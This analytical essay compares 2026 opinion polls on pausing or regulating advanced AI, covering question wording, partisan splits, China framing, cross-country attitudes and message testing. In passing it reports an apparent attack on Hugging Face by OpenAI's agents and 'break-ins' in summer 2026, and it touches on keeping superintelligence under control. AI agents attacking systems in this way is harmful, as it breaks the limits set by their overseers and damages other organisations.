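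Trump's voters were especially keen to keep a lead over other countries, according to Goddard. A poll later that month by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, shows the split by party more clearly, though its question was about speed rather than a pause. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of 2,140 adults held that view, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. AP-NORC draws its sample from a randomly recruited panel, which makes this one of the more reliable polls on AI.

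### How the alternative changes the answer

The AI Policy Institute, a research group in Washington, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June. Respondents came from online panels that people choose to join, so the sample is weaker than AP-NORC's, but the institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording and the split by party. One option would have made it illegal "for the time being" to build systems more powerful than existing ones, until research had proved them safe. The institute calls this a ban, but it is closer to a pause because it has a condition for ending.

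| Share who supported | All | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The halt, rather than no regulation | 63% | 73% | 56% | 60% |
| The halt, rather than mandatory guardrails | 21% | 26% | 18% | 19% |
| Building nothing smarter than humans until developers can demonstrate control | 82% | 84% | 83% | 79% |
| Shared safety standards with other countries | 55% | 55% | 49% | 60% |

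The same people answered both questions about the halt, so at least 42% preferred it to no regulation but did not prefer it to guardrails. A campaigner for a pause and a company lobbying against one could each quote this survey accurately. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports a similar pattern for data centres, with support for a local ban falling from 57% to 38% when the alternative is a data centre with AI rules instead of one without.

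This result may not show that most voters want rules rather than a halt, because the guardrails in the question would prevent AI "from evading human control", and advocates of a pause say that nobody yet knows how to build such guardrails. Voters who chose them were choosing both safety and progress, which may not be possible. A fairer question would include the fact that experts disagree about whether the guardrails would work.

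The 82% in the third row is also weaker evidence of support than it looks. People tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, and this one mentions no drawbacks. The October 2025 statement on superintelligence is similar, which may be one reason it attracted such different signatories.

Other wordings produce results between these extremes. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. In October, over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, according to *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026). The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a prohibition, found that just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause "until safety is proven". Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development,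 and many respondents must therefore have supported both.

Most of these people care more about other issues. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a September poll of 1,502 registered voters in which half said AI was moving too fast, but AI ranked last among 13 issues they cared about. The poll was commissioned by a new organisation founded by Alex Bores, whom the AI industry had opposed when he ran for Congress. The organisation had no obvious reason to publicise the low ranking, which makes that result more believable. A legislator could reasonably conclude that they would lose few votes by opposing a pause.

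### Mentioning China

Americans can still favor caution when a survey question mentions China. In December 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported that eight in ten voters preferred careful development, while two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that about eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but slightly fewer than half said this about competing with China.

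The argument about rivals is more popular when the alternative is freedom for companies. The AI Policy Institute asked voters whether they cared more about keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and preserving the country's strategic advantage, or about letting developers innovate, and 71% chose the first while 17% chose the second. A politician who wants strict export controls can therefore count on a good deal of support, but the same voters don't necessarily want American companies to race.

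The parties differ most over working with other countries. When Fox News (2026) asked in May whether the United States should coordinate AI regulation with other countries or act independently, voters split 51% to 49%. Six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate, while six in ten Republicans wanted to act alone. Yet Republicans supported shared standards by 49% to 33% in an AI Policy Institute poll, even though the institute told respondents that China might continue without restrictions. Its question also compared the standards to agreements on nuclear technology and aviation, which may have made them sound more familiar. Because the pollsters asked different questions of different samples, comparing their results can't show how much of the gap is due to the word "China".

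The parties hold similar views on most other questions about AI. Matt Levendusky of the Annenberg Public Policy Center finds this striking because they are so far apart on almost everything else.

### Comparing countries

Pollsters who survey many countries usually ask about AI in general. In spring 2024 the polling company Ipsos asked people in 32 countries whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks. Stanford University's *AI Index* reports that 83% of respondents in China, 80% in Indonesia and 77% in Thailand said yes, compared with 40% in Canada, 39% in the United States and 36% in the Netherlands.

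These figures suggest that developing countries are more optimistic, but other surveys fit the pattern less well. In 25 countries, Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) found more people concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. About half of adults in the United States, Italy and Australia were mainly concerned, but so were about half in Brazil. The share was lowest in South Korea, a rich country, at 16%.

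There are several possible explanations for the differences:

- **Income.** Within rich countries, better-off people are more optimistic. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a survey that found this across the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. In April 2026, Fox News (2026) found that 43% of American voters viewed AI favourably, but 54% did in households with incomes of $100,000 or more. If income alone explained the international pattern, Indonesians would be gloomier than Americans.
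- **Growth.** A middle-aged person in China has seen incomes multiply as new technology arrived, while many Americans of the same age have seen factories close. This could explain why Chinese respondents expect more from AI, but it doesn't explain Brazil and South Korea on its own.
- **Trust in government.** Pew found that 89% of Indians trusted their own country to regulate AI well, compared with 44% of Americans. People may be less afraid of a technology if they expect someone competent to control it. But people who like AI may also be readier to trust those in charge of it.
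- **Use of AI.** People who use AI may become more comfortable with it, or people who are already comfortable may use it more. A single survey can't separate the two.
- **Age.** In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 41% of Americans under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those 65 and over. Half of Indians are younger than about 29, and half of Italians are older than about 48, so some of the difference between countries may be a difference between generations.

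Many of these surveys also leave out the poor. For a survey Google commissioned, Ipsos (2026) interviewed roughly 21,000 adults online in 21 countries, including Brazil and India, but hundreds of millions of Indians don't use the internet. If half of a country's adults are online and 80% of those online think AI does more good than harm, the share of all adults who think so could be anything from 40%, if everyone offline disagrees, to 90%, if everyone offline agrees. Pew avoids much of this problem by interviewing people face to face in poorer countries. However, only 14% of Indians told Pew they had heard a lot about AI, and people who have barely heard of it may not have a settled opinion about it.

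Even accurate national averages hide differences of opinion within a country, so they don't represent the view of a whole culture. Diffusion's *UK AI Compass Report*, based on a survey of 2,911 British adults and five focus groups, describes at least six ways of thinking about AI. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* reports that men were more positive than women in all nine countries of another survey. Averages also don't distinguish developmentalists from decolonial critics. An Indonesian who likes AI on her phone might still object to a data centre beside her village.

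People who are optimistic about AI don't necessarily oppose limits on it either. *Politico* asked about a pause only in rich countries, so its results can't show what Indonesians or Nigerians think. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an experiment in seven countries in which people chose between packages of rules. The researchers varied the features at random to see which ones people wanted. On average, people favoured safety over innovation, and international rules over national ones, especially for military AI. Governments that refuse outside limits in the name of sovereignty may therefore care more about sovereignty than their citizens do.

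In the same experiment, people who distrusted technology companies were not significantly more likely to support regulation. That is a little surprising if many supporters see regulation mainly as a way to restrain those companies, as socialists do.

Many Americans share one developmentalist worry. In June 2026, 51% told Pew Research Center (2026) that AI would widen the gap between rich and poor countries, while 7% said it would narrow it. Someone with this worry could support wider access to AI or a pause.

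### How experts disagree

Polls show how many people hold an opinion but not how they reached it. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied the reasoning behind opinions on AI risk in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, an American interview programme, from April 2018 to March 2026. They collected 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and effects.

They used language models to break each argument into premises of five kinds: claims about present facts, forecasts, claims about causes, definitions and values. Two models did each task separately and a third combined their answers. The models also filled in premises that speakers had left unstated. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the resulting arguments and had no reservations about 196 of them.

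The models then compared every optimistic argument with every pessimistic one on the same topic, even when the speakers had never met. They looked for "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled all the others. If people disagreed equally about everything, each kind of premise would make up the same share of root disagreements as it does of all premises.

| Kind of premise | Existential risk: premises | Existential risk: root disagreements | Jobs: premises | Jobs: root disagreements |
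|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% | 29.0% | 37.8% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| Present facts | 38.6% | 19.0% | 33.8% | 7.5% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% | 15.8% | 6.7% |

About two-thirds of the root disagreements on existential risk concerned causes or predictions, only about a tenth concerned values, and the rest concerned definitions. In arguments about AI companions, by contrast, speakers often disagreed about what a good human relationship is, although that part of the sample was too small for a firm conclusion.

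The disagreement between the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy is typical. Both consider extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about how quickly AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, so that people can develop defences along the way, such as personal assistants that block manipulative AI much as a filter blocks spam. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because developers would have to keep extremely complex software free of errors for a hundred years or more.

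This is encouraging, since evidence changes forecasts more easily than it changes values. But the study only covers disagreement about whether AI is dangerous, and two people who both put the risk at 5% could still disagree about a pause because one fears a powerful state and the other fears powerful companies. The podcast's guests also include many researchers and executives. The Kenyan data workers or Chilean residents whom decolonial critics write about might have disagreed with them about values more often. The episodes end before the break-ins of summer 2026, so some of the forecasts may have changed since.

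### Testing messages

Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which reasons would make Americans sign a petition or contact a representative. In October 2025 they wrote three messages on each of six themes. Each respondent saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children and then weapons of mass destruction. Messages about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about existential risk came last.

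Existential risk came fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24, rather than last. Messages about weapons, the theme closest to national security, appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, while people aged 25 to 34 responded most to messages about inequality. None of the themes was specifically about corporate power.

This method ranks messages against each other, so even the lowest-ranked message could be persuasive. Someone who finds job losses more compelling than extinction might be persuaded by both, or by neither. Trippenbach and colleagues also want to mobilise the public, so they were looking for effective messages rather than for what people believe.

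A real incident may make the extinction argument more persuasive than better phrasing would. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played scripts about AI to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the first script relied on warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. The second script instead described the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Most participants had not heard of it, many were horrified, and catastrophe no longer seemed far-fetched to them.

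The groups were small, and Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time, so it is uncertain how much of the effect came from the story. Still, the result fits many conservatives' suspicion of industry leaders.

In the first round, participants supported six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives were more willing to accept specific rules than "more regulation" in general. Some conservative men feared that nothing would make China restrain itself, but most of these men supported a binding international agreement. Their concern about China made their support conditional.

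### Do frames cause opposition?

A voter who says he opposes a pause because it would help China may hold that view for that reason, or he may oppose a pause because Trump does and mention China only when a pollster asks. His survey answers would look the same either way. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), which maps how survey answers are related, finds that people who see AI mainly as a risk seem to form their opinions more ideologically than those who see it as an opportunity. The study can't show whether ideology produced the fear or fear attracted people to the ideology.

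Trump called the danger a hoax on 14 September. When AP-NORC began polling ten days later, most Republicans still said AI was developing too fast. He may have persuaded some Republicans, but to know how many, pollsters would have had to ask the same question just before he spoke.

Experiments can better show why people support or oppose a pause. Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about existential risk make people somewhat more worried about it, but they didn't ask about a pause. Researchers could give randomly chosen groups different reasons for a pause, such as extinction, jobs, corporate power or national security, and then ask everyone the same question about it. They could also remove an objection, for example by telling opponents who cite China that inspectors could verify a Chinese pause. If many of them then supported a pause, concern about China was a real cause of their opposition.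 If hardly any changed their minds, it was probably only a way of expressing that opposition.

Support for a halt fell by 42 points when voters could choose guardrails instead, the largest shift in any of these surveys. Changing the reason for a halt had less effect. Public support for a pause may therefore depend less on which account of the danger people accept than on whether they think a milder measure would work.
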